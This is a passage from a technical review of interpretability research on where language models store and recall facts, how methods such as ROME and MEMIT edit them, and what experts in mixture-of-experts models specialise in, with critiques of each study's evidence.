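Severing or cancelling feed-forward outputs at the subject tests retrieval, and blocking attention from the final position tests delivery. Neither directly tests storage, so Meng and colleagues tried to change the weights. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a memory that turns a key k into a value v = Wk. These keys and values are unrelated to those of attention. The key k\* is the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token. A search finds the value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, and ROME then changes the matrix to

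W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text and reduces the change along directions that are common in other text.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false facts to insert into a model, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the false answer more probable than the true one for 100% of the original prompts and 96% of paraphrased ones. Edits generalised best when made at the subject's last token around layer 18, close to the layers that causal tracing had identified.

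Successful edits are still weak evidence of where a model stores facts. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that training stored it there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues more generally that a successful edit at a suggested location does not prove that the location was necessary or the best choice.

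Attention weights also hold some facts. Among cases where attention extracted the answer, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights directly link the subject to that answer in 30% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 39% for GPT-J. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes retrieval from feed-forward layers as the standard account, but cites later work in which the contributions of several mechanisms add up to the answer.

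### Three interventions on 17 models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested this account on five GPT models, three Llama models, five Qwen2.5 models and four DeepSeek-R1 distillations. The distillations are Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model. The researchers used 100 CounterFact sentences that the models completed correctly and examined the last token of each sentence's subject.

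The first intervention was *restoring* activations, as in causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the large effects came from the early feed-forward layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the distilled model built on it, early attention layers also had large effects.

Choe and colleagues restored the residual stream and then replaced the output of either attention or the feed-forward layer with its corrupted value. If these Qwen models retrieved facts in early attention, replacing its output should have removed the effect, but it made little difference.

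They suspected that they had missed the layers that matter, so they used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality best known from income statistics, to find where the effects were concentrated. For L layers with effects e₁ to e_L, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2L Σᵢ eᵢ)

The coefficient is 0 if all layers have the same effect and close to 1 if one layer has all of it. In the two Qwen-based models, attention's effect was concentrated in the fourth layer, while in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B the effects were more even. The coefficient compares layers within one component, so a high value for attention does not mean attention matters more than the feed-forward layers. Choe and colleagues then severed the layers identified this way. The table gives the share of the restoring effect that disappeared.

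| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

In this test, all four models depend on feed-forward layers, and Qwen depends on attention no more than Llama does. Choe and colleagues concluded that severing does not fully suppress attention, because information can reach the same place by other routes.

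Choe and colleagues tested this with a *knockout*, setting the output of either attention or the feed-forward layers to zero at the subject's last token. They did this in five consecutive layers at a time, moving the window through the model. After each knockout, they counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. A token counted if its similarity to some word from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject was at least 0.7, on a scale where identical words score 1. By this measure, "laptop" is a match for "computer" (0.71), but "cinema" is not quite a match for "movie" (0.68). In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the count fell sharply when the window covered early feed-forward layers. In the two Qwen-based models, it also fell sharply when the window covered early attention layers. Choe and colleagues take this as evidence that Qwen stores a substantial part of its facts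 in early attention.

### What the Qwen result shows

The knockout is good evidence that Qwen needs early attention at the subject's last token, which agrees with Venkatesh's finding that removing layer-0 attention ruins recall in two Qwen models. It is much weaker evidence that early attention stores the facts, because early attention may instead gather the parts of the name so that the feed-forward layers can look up the full name.

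This explanation would also account for why the restoring and severing tests disagree. In the restoring test, a clean attention output brings information about the subject into a run that has lost it, and the later feed-forward layers can then retrieve the attributes. In the severing test, the restored residual stream already contains that information, so attention adds little, but the feed-forward layers still have to look up the attributes. On this reading, severing worked correctly, and the two tests measured different things.

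Choe and colleagues tested whether multi-token names cause the Qwen pattern. They repeated the restoring test with 100 single-token subjects, and Qwen2.5-1.5B still showed stronger early attention effects than the GPT models. This weighs against a simple version of the explanation that early attention gathers the parts of a name. But a head can also attend to its own position, so its clean output still carries the identity of a single-token subject. Repeating the knockout on these subjects would be more informative because their names have no parts to gather.

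The measure is also indirect, because a high count means that the model produces words related to the subject, whether or not it answers the prompt correctly.

Other evidence suggests a difference of degree. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used gradients to estimate which layers matter for recall in several language models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In all of them, both early feed-forward layers and early attention at the subject's tokens contributed. Meng and colleagues had already found stronger early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2.

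Venhoff and colleagues also tested early retrieval in a setting where it fails. Some models that accept images recognise the object in a picture only in their middle layers, after the early feed-forward layers have run, and they answer questions about it less accurately than the text models they were built from. Copying early feed-forward outputs from the text model into three such models recovered an average of 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when the outputs were copied to random positions. The early feed-forward outputs therefore contain information that later layers can use to answer the questions, although much of the gap remained.

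### Exceptions within families

The contrast between Qwen and the other families is less consistent across all 17 models. In the knockout test, recall in Llama-3.1-8B depended on early feed-forward layers, as it did in GPT-2 XL. In Llama-3.2-3B, the large drop came from knocking out early attention, although restoring attention in that model had shown no clear effect. In the restoring test, early attention contributed notably in GPT-2 Large, but not in GPT-2 Small or GPT-2 Medium.

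The DeepSeek distillations mostly resembled the models they came from. The Llama-based one, with 8 billion parameters, depended on early feed-forward layers. In the Qwen-based ones, restoring pointed to both components. The knockout confirmed this at 14 billion parameters but gave inconsistent results at 7 billion. Training on R1's outputs apparently did not move recall, so the cause of the difference was probably already present in the original Qwen and Llama models.

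Choe and colleagues looked for an architectural cause of the difference and did not find one. Grouped-query attention does not explain it here either, since Llama and Qwen2.5 both use it. Nor does the width of the feed-forward layers, because Llama-3.1-8B has wider layers than both the 1.5B and the 14B Qwen models. The number of attention heads does not explain it, since Qwen2.5-1.5B has 336 and Qwen2.5-14B has 1,920, yet both showed the attention pattern. Vocabulary size does not explain it, since Llama-3.2-1B is closer to Qwen in vocabulary size but closer to GPT-2 XL in where it recalls facts.

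Choe and colleagues found no clear effect when they restored attention in GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers. This does not fit Meng and colleagues' suggestion that early attention would stand out in models with fewer layers because those models must gather the subject's name in just one or two layers.

### Models that fill in masked words

A masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, instead of predicting the next one. To write an answer, it starts with a row of masks and replaces them over several steps. Every position can attend to the text on both sides, so the first token of a name can receive information from the last.

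Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two masked diffusion models with left-to-right models of similar size, pairing LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. LLaDA was trained from scratch, while Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights. For each model, they traced more than 500 facts and reported the effect of restoring as a percentage of the probability the noise had removed.

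All four models had an early site at the subject's last token, and the feed-forward layers produced most of its effect. In Qwen and Dream, early attention also contributed, but less. This contradicts the stronger claim that Qwen recalls facts mainly through attention, but not the knockout result, because Park and Jo zeroed only feed-forward outputs, and only in the two diffusion models. Nobody has yet run both knockouts on the same Qwen model and measured the probability of the right answer.

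The early site was much weaker in the diffusion models. Effects are stronger for facts to which a model assigns higher probabilities, so Park and Jo compared each pair of models on facts to which both assigned similar probabilities. The peak in LLaDA was still only 18% to 57% as high as in Llama, and the peak in Dream was 41% to 72% as high as in Qwen. Park and Jo conclude that recall happens at the same location but is spread over more layers and positions.

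### Mamba

Mamba replaces both attention and feed-forward layers with a single kind of block. Its output o, which the model adds to the residual stream, is

o = W_o (s ⊗ g)

Here s carries information from earlier tokens through the recurrent state, g is a gate that depends only on the current position's vector, ⊗ multiplies s and g element by element, and W_o is the output matrix.

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size. They swapped the subject for another instead of adding noise, such as Pelé for Michael Jordan in a prompt about which sport he played. Across 400 facts, restoring the residual stream had a strong effect at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers, and at the final token in late layers. A transformer shows the same two sites.

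Retrieval in Mamba has a clear position and range of layers, but no single component is responsible for it. The recurrent output s had a strong effect only at the late site, much like attention in a transformer. No Mamba component matched Pythia's feed-forward layers, which act strongly only at the early site. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak. When Sen Sharma and colleagues severed each part at the subject's last token, severing the whole block output o did the most damage, followed by the gate and then the recurrent output.

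The layers that deliver information to later tokens were easier to locate. Blocking the subject's information from reaching later tokens hurt the model's predictions in the earliest layers, where the model combines the parts of the name, and again in layers 43 to 48. Blocking the other words, which specify the relation, had its largest effect in the early-to-middle layers and reduced the answer's probability by up to half. Geva and colleagues had found the same order in GPT models, with the relation arriving before the subject. The intervention is less precise in Mamba because it blocks a token's information from reaching any later position, whereas researchers can cut a single attention link in a transformer.

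ROME also works in Mamba. Edits to any of three matrices succeeded across a range of early and middle layers, and edits to W_o worked best overall. After about layer 43, where delivery begins, edits to W_o generalised less well to paraphrases.

### Does reading order create the recall site?

Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that the shared location comes from the task. A model that reads from left to right cannot identify Michael Jordan until it reaches "Jordan". Looking up his attributes at that point makes them available to every later position. If training favours lookup at the end of the name for this reason, the same site should appear whatever components the model has. They expect this to hold for future left-to-right architectures too.

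If reading order matters because it determines when the model can recognise the subject, lookup should happen earlier in the subject whenever the first word is enough. Some exceptions in GPT-2 XL fit this prediction. When the subject was "Windows Media Player" and the answer was Microsoft, Meng and colleagues found the decisive lookup at "Windows", which already identifies the company. The last word was also not decisive for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric".

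Diffusion models are a harder test of the argument. They can recognise the whole name from any of its positions, so the argument gives no reason for lookup to happen at the last one. Park and Jo traced five diffusion models, three of them in an additional comparison, and still found the strongest effect at the last position in four. Dream and two of the additional models are poor test cases because they started from the weights of left-to-right models and could have inherited the lookup position. LLaDA did not start from such weights, but LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA with further training, so the two count as only one independent case.

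LLaDA alone shows that a model can have this site without reading left to right. But its peak is far weaker than Llama's, and Dream, which started from a left-to-right model, lost less of its peak relative to Qwen. This fits a weaker version of the argument, in which left-to-right reading makes recall more concentrated at the end of the name but isn't the only cause. The fifth diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, adds some further support, because it started from GPT-2 Medium, whose effect peaks at the last subject token, and after conversion the peak was at the first subject token.

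LLaDA and Llama also differ in training data and objective, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reading order. A fairer test would train two models on the same text, one with access to later tokens and one without.

### Editing facts in a new model

Editing experiments give little reason to follow Choe and colleagues' recommendation that methods for editing Qwen target attention more than feed-forward layers. Park and Jo inserted 500 CounterFact facts at once into the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-7B, using MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads the change over several layers. All 500 edits succeeded on the prompts they targeted, compared with 494 in Llama-3-8B. An edit can work even if the original fact came partly from attention, because it only has to write a new value where later layers will read it.

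After an edit, the new answer also seems to reach the final position through attention, as unedited answers do. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) compared GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B before and after edits by several methods, and found that attention in the middle and late layers produced most of the shift towards the new answer. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) instead edits both attention and feed-forward layers, in proportion to their measured importance.

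The best layers to edit vary between models. Park and Jo tried every block of four consecutive layers and got the best results with layers 1 to 4 in Llama-3-8B, 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 4 to 7 in both LLaDA and Dream. Causal tracing predicted which layers would be good to edit in LLaDA, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but not in Dream, where the correlation was 0.33. An engineer with a new model can therefore use tracing to narrow the search, but needs to test edits to choose the layers. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) tries to avoid most of those tests by using gradients to find one layer that works for nearly all facts. In a mixture-of-experts model, the engineer also has to decide which experts to edit.

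Short answers can make an editing method look more reliable than it is. Most CounterFact answers are a single token. With four-token answers, Park and Jo's success rate fell only from 100% to 95% in Qwen, but from 97% to 34% in Dream and from 92% to 27% in LLaDA. The edit location was the same for all lengths. Success fell further in the diffusion models because MEMIT had optimised each edit for a fully masked answer, while these models fill in a long answer over several steps, with some of its tokens already in place. Including partly completed answers in the optimisation raised success on four-token answers to 80% in Dream and 73% in LLaDA.

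Edits can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this damage to the matrix C in the editing formula. If C comes from Wikipedia text, it protects the directions the model uses for encyclopedic prose but not those it uses for mathematics and code. After 20,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems was 10.9% with C from Wikipedia and 79.9% with C from text the model generated itself. A test that checks only the edited facts and similar ones would miss this loss.

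## What the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise in

The recall experiments treated each feed-forward layer as a single component, but most leading open-weight models now divide these layers into experts. The evidence mostly suggests that experts don't divide neatly by subject, with one handling medicine and another computer code. Three recent accounts instead describe them as specialists in narrow tasks, as bundles of unrelated features, or as a by-product of how the model arranges its internal vectors.

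### How a router chooses experts

The router multiplies a token's residual stream vector x by a matrix with one row per expert. This gives expert i the score sᵢ = rᵢ · x, where rᵢ is that expert's row. The softmax function turns the scores into weights gᵢ, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest weights. Its output is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Take a token whose vector has just two numbers, x = (2, 1), and a layer that runs two of its four experts.

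| Expert | Router row | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.66 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.01 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0.09 |

The router picks experts 1 and 2. Some models then rescale the chosen weights to sum to one, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 outputs (1, −1) and expert 2 outputs (0, 2), the layer adds 0.73 × (1, −1) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (0.73, −0.19) to the residual stream. Experts 3 and 4 do no computation for this token.

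OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model that several of these studies use, has 16 layers with 64 experts each and 1,024 neurons per expert. It runs eight experts per layer for each token.

Left alone, a router tends to send almost everything to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing penalty, which they add to the training loss:

L = α N Σ fₑ Pₑ

Here N is the number of experts, fₑ is the share of tokens that go to expert e, Pₑ is the average weight the router gives it, and α is a small constant such as 0.01. With four experts and one choice per token, the penalty is α when use is perfectly even and 4α when every token goes to one expert at full weight. The penalty does not depend on what the tokens are about, so it can push tokens on the same subject towards different experts.

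### Superposition, and why routing might reduce it

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular.

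Three features can share two dimensions, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, measuring along either of the other directions gives −0.5, and setting negative numbers to zero removes this error. When two are active together, each appears at half its true strength, so superposition works well only for features that rarely occur together.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), they are perpendicular and do not interfere, but both neurons still respond to both features.

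Routing could reduce superposition because a feature has to share space only with other features that reach the same expert. A neuron reserved for a rare feature also uses no computation when its expert is not running. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea in toy models that compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. The dense model, which has no experts, kept all 20 dimensions in one block, while the mixture-of-experts models divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts with the same total number of parameters.

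The dense model packed the most features into each dimension. Features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose, and the models with experts tended to stay near one. The dense model also reconstructed its input more accurately in every condition, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Part of the reduction in superposition came from the models with experts representing fewer features.

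Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the effect to the share of experts that run, but that share barely changed in this comparison (25%, 20% and 25%). The result is therefore better evidence for the effect of having more, smaller experts. They also use "monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition", and did not test whether single neurons line up with single features. Nor was superposition lower in every case. In another set of toy models with ordinary random starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly.

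These models had no attention and were not trained on language. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) sets up a more realistic test by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192 neurons from a model trained on natural language. The dense layer matched the sparse layer's outputs with a normalised squared error of 0.078. A narrow dense layer can therefore approximate a much wider sparse one, as the superposition account requires.

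### Experts as specialists in narrow tasks

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in real language models. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, such as whether a token is a noun, a LaTeX subscript, part of a loop in code, or all digits.

For each concept, they chose the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a probe on those neurons alone, with k ranging from 1 to 64. If a probe on one neuron works nearly as well as a probe on 64, the concept has something close to its own neuron. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

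A probe that read a single neuron was often nearly enough in the mixture-of-experts models but did much worse in the dense models, where scores improved as probes read more neurons. OLMoE-1B-7B also outperformed OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters on each token. Since the two have similar total sizes, Herbst and colleagues concluded that routing explains the difference better than size. Scores were also higher in models that run a smaller share of their experts, with Qwen3-30B-A3B (8 of 128) well ahead of Mixtral-8x7B (2 of 8).

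They then described whole experts. For each one, they collected the 20 passages in which it added the largest vector to the residual stream. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from these passages and the words the expert promoted. In OLMoE, one expert in layer 15 closes LaTeX brackets, and one in layer 1 completes chemical names after endings such as "-amine". An expert in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues call these experts fine-grained task specialists. Some work within one domain, but their labels describe operations they perform there.

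A test of the labels used new prompts on which a labelled OLMoE expert should promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors to that word in its layer. OLMoE runs eight experts per layer, so any expert that runs and promotes the word will be in the top eight. The result is still some evidence for the labels, because an expert picked at random would run only 12.5% of the time.

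The control prompts are weaker evidence of specialisation, because the experts stayed inactive on 80% of prompts written for other experts, and a random expert would be inactive on about 87.5% of tokens.

Another test grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's tokens departed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the words that experts promoted departed much further with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which Herbst and colleagues took as evidence of narrow specialisation. But finer clusters tend to raise this measure for any expert, probably even one in a broad subject, because splitting a category can only reveal differences.

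### Why the probing comparison favours experts

For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer of a dense model and the best expert of a mixture-of-experts model. OLMo-7B has 32 layers, while OLMoE has 1,024 experts. The highest of 1,024 noisy scores will usually be further above its true value than the highest of 32.

They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. They began with 5,000 tokens per concept, so an average OLMoE expert would receive about 625, and a quarter of those would form the probe's test set. The table extends this calculation to other models, assuming even routing.

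| Model | Share of experts run | Experts to choose from | Tokens per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 1,250 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 768 | 625 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | about 310 |

Among these four models, those with sparser routing also have more candidates and smaller test sets. Both differences make the best score more likely to be high by chance, so picking the best-scoring candidate could by itself produce some of the trend that Herbst and colleagues attribute to cleaner neurons.

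The router's filter may matter even more. Suppose 90% of the test tokens reaching one expert are punctuation. A classifier that always answers "punctuation" would then have an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neuron's activation. Herbst and colleagues balanced the examples before filtering and describe no rebalancing afterwards. A search for the best expert would therefore tend to find experts like this one, where the router has already filtered out most of the other tokens.

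They acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, and their choice is reasonable for studying what an expert represents when it is active. It is less suitable for comparing experts with dense layers, which have to separate the concept from all other text. A fairer test would choose the expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, give both kinds of model the same number of candidates, and include tokens the expert never receives, counting its neurons as zero on those tokens. If a gap remained after these changes, it would be good evidence that the experts' neurons are cleaner.

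### Experts as bundles of unrelated features

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that text contains far more specific topics, constructions and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert has to take many of them. They compare two hypotheses about which categories an expert takes. Under the *domain specialisation hypothesis*, the categories are related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under the *superposed specialisation hypothesis*, which they favour, the categories have little to do with one another.

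Their main theoretical argument is that superposition applies to experts as well as neurons. Two unrelated categories rarely appear together, so one expert can serve both with little interference. They add that load balancing may scatter related text, because its penalty pushes the router to spread tokens over all the experts even when a training batch covers only a few subjects.

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the residual stream into features, then estimated which features lead the router to choose each expert. They measured an expert's margin, which is its score minus the score it has to beat to be among the chosen k. In the example above, expert 2 has a score of 1 and has to beat 0, so its margin is 1, while expert 4 has a score of 0 and has to beat 1, so its margin is −1. They used gradients to estimate how much the margin would fall without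 a given feature, and favoured features that supported an expert mainly on tokens it received.

They took the top 20 features for each expert, had a language model describe each feature, and grouped the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert has one domain, they reasoned, its 20 features should all be in one cluster. Random features would occupy about 16.6 clusters, since

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

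Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert's features are therefore more alike than random ones but still cover many subjects.

Lasy and colleagues passed about 10 million tokens from 16 kinds of text, including legal, scientific and code collections, through gpt-oss-20b. A few experts received far more tokens from one source than its share of the total would predict, but most received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to its share. Similarly, Mixtral's developers had earlier found no obvious assignment of experts by topic.

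### How much the clusters show

The figure of 11 depends heavily on the number of clusters. Twenty random features would nearly always occupy all the clusters if there were five, and almost 20 if there were 1,000. A broad domain such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so expecting an expert's features to fall in just one is too strict a test of the domain hypothesis. The comparison with chance is more useful, but the figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. Unequal clusters would lower it, bringing it closer to the experts' 11. Shuffling the real features among experts and counting again would give a better baseline.

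Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to only one expert. If two experts specialise in medicine, one might be assigned most of the strong medical features, leaving the other with a weaker and more varied set that could make it look more mixed than it is.

The clusters also group features by the text they respond to, not by what the expert does with that text. An expert that closes brackets might respond to features for LaTeX formulas, JavaScript functions and legal citations, which would be in different clusters even though the expert performs the same operation each time. The result is therefore evidence against experts that specialise in one subject, but much weaker evidence against the task specialists that Herbst and colleagues describe. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group text by its content or by the processing it needs.

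They present more direct evidence against single-task labels. They labelled experts with their own method, which uses 45 features per expert, and with Herbst and colleagues' method. A language model then used each label to predict whether that expert would receive tokens in new passages, 15% of which were positive examples. The table gives mean F1 scores.

| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
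|---|---|---|
| Labels from 45 features | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Labels by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |

In OLMoE, 19% of the labels produced by the earlier method were so narrow that they scored zero. Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but half of their test passages were positive examples, so always answering yes would score 0.67. They also took the positive examples from the passages where the expert contributed most.

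Because of that last choice, the tests measure different things. Herbst and colleagues describe when an expert contributes strongly, while Lasy and colleagues describe when the router selects it. An expert can receive a token and add almost nothing to the residual stream, so a label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" could correctly describe an expert's strongest effects and still fail to predict most of the tokens routed to it. Some of the longer descriptions combine subjects with no obvious link, such as C and C++ preprocessor directives with herbs and spices, but they still predict routing only moderately well.

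### Routing as a product of geometry

In Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, specialisation follows from the arrangement of the vectors that enter the router. If R is the router matrix, the scores of two tokens differ by

R x₁ − R x₂ = R (x₁ − x₂)

Two tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar scores, and will usually go to the same experts unless two scores are nearly tied. Wang and colleagues confirmed this pattern in five models. Their results support their claim that similar vectors are sufficient for similar expert use, but not their claim that they are necessary, because tokens with very different vectors often got similar scores too. In the example above, the vector (1, 3) also goes to experts 1 and 2, although it points in quite a different direction from (2, 1).

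Context changes these vectors, and the choice of experts changes with them. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to largely the same experts in everyday text as in text about coding, but the experts increasingly differed in later layers.

Wang and colleagues also show that the resulting patterns can be hard to interpret. They took 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions, ran them through three mixture-of-experts models, and compared the experts that handled 80% of each solution's tokens. Solutions to the same question by different models shared about 60% of their experts, and so did solutions to different questions by the same model.

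The way a solution is written evidently affects routing about as much as the question does, so it would be hard to infer the question from a list of the experts used. That effect on routing is consistent with the task-specialist account, which suggests that experts handle notation, phrasing or steps in an argument. All the texts were mathematical, so the comparison cannot show whether mathematics and law use different experts. Elsewhere in the paper, two passages tended to have less similar vectors when one came from a mathematics collection and the other from a general web collection than when both came from the same collection. Passages with less similar vectors also tended to have less similar expert use.

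In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same set of experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss on such prompts by less than 10%. Once the model began to write its answer, its choice of experts diverged, and removing the other 20 did much more damage. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts overlap during reading because gpt-oss prepares the same opening tokens for every answer. They did not find a comparable overlap in ERNIE-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, so the effect seems to depend on training as well as architecture.

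### What the geometric account rules out

The geometric account is compatible with meaningful specialisation. A router can send similar vectors to the same expert for good reasons, if similar vectors stand for similar content or need similar processing. Lasy and colleagues in fact rely on the router's linearity. If features f with directions d_f and strengths z_f approximately add up to the router's input, then

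sᵢ ≈ Σ z_f (rᵢ · d_f)

so each expert's score is approximately a sum of contributions from features. Researchers who understand the features can explain much of the routing. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, simple classifiers that read these features predicted routing with an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for predictions from token identity alone.

The account does rule out a router that identifies subjects by a rule independent of how the model represents them. Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that specialisation comes from the representations, not from the routing architecture. Their experiments do not establish this, because training adjusts the router and the rest of the model together, so the need to divide work among experts may have helped to shape the representations.

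Load balancing could affect how the experts divide the work. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that a load-balancing penalty makes the router ignore any direction that all token vectors share. In gpt-oss-20b, where the vectors grow more alike with depth, the router did suppress the shared direction. Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts without such a penalty, showed no sign of suppression, but its vectors did not grow more alike, so there was less to suppress.

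The proof may explain an earlier finding that models lose specialisation when developers compute the penalty on small batches. Tokens in a small batch have more in common, and what they have in common changes from batch to batch. This supports the second argument of Lasy and colleagues, but it is unclear how far this applies to OLMoE. OLMoE trains on batches of 4 million tokens, which should cover many subjects unless its developers computed the penalty on smaller parts of each batch.

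Training can also align experts directly with human categories such as tasks. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compares three training objectives. Ordinary prediction loss, with or without load balancing, left each task spread over many experts. Adding a loss that rewards routing by task sent most of each task to one expert, with similar accuracy.

### Clean neurons inside a mixed expert

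Herbst and colleagues argue that an expert's neurons mostly respond to single concepts, and that the router sends the expert a group of related tokens. If both claims are true, the expert as a whole should have one describable function. Lasy and colleagues dispute only the second claim, and point out that an expert could represent each of its features cleanly even if the features are unrelated.

Imagine an expert that receives both preprocessor directives and names of spices. One of its neurons responds only to the directives and another only to the spices. A one-neuron probe would find each concept easily, so the probing study would show the two concepts as cleanly separated. The expert's most predictive features would still fall into separate clusters, and an accurate description of its routing would have to mention both subjects. The two sets of results are therefore compatible if Herbst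 and colleagues give up the claim that the expert as a whole has a single function.

Lasy and colleagues also suggest a stronger possibility, that an expert reuses the same neurons for different computations on unrelated inputs. The neuron for directives would then also respond to spices, which would do little harm because the two rarely appear together. Both the expert and its individual neurons would be mixed.

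An experiment could separate these possibilities by taking experts with two clearly unrelated groups of features and checking whether the same neurons respond to both. Patching whole experts would not settle this, because it replaces the output of all their neurons at once. If different neurons respond to each group, a researcher could remove an expert's processing of spices without affecting its processing of code, and the neuron would be a better unit than the expert for tracing a specific function.

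### Whether neurons in dense models are really mixed

The comparison between sparse and dense models assumes that ordinary neurons are badly mixed, and several recent studies dispute this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition. Most of these came from InceptionV1, an image model in which almost no last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that with later architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret.

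Cammarata argues that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata presents the essay's overall view as a working hypothesis.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in the dense model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one job, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

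If these studies are right, dense neurons may be less polysemantic than the probing results suggest. A one-neuron probe tests whether a concept has its own neuron, not whether each neuron responds to only one concept. A dense layer could have dozens of neurons that each respond to one kind of noun, and none that responds to nouns in general. A probe for nouns would then need many neurons, even though none of them is polysemantic. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router might send one expert only a few kinds of noun, and a single neuron could cover those. Narrower inputs could therefore explain part of the gap that Herbst and colleagues found, even if expert and dense neurons are equally polysemantic.

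Some evidence for clean neurons also comes from a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the model's most active neurons for each token. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, raised the loss by just 2.9%, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026).

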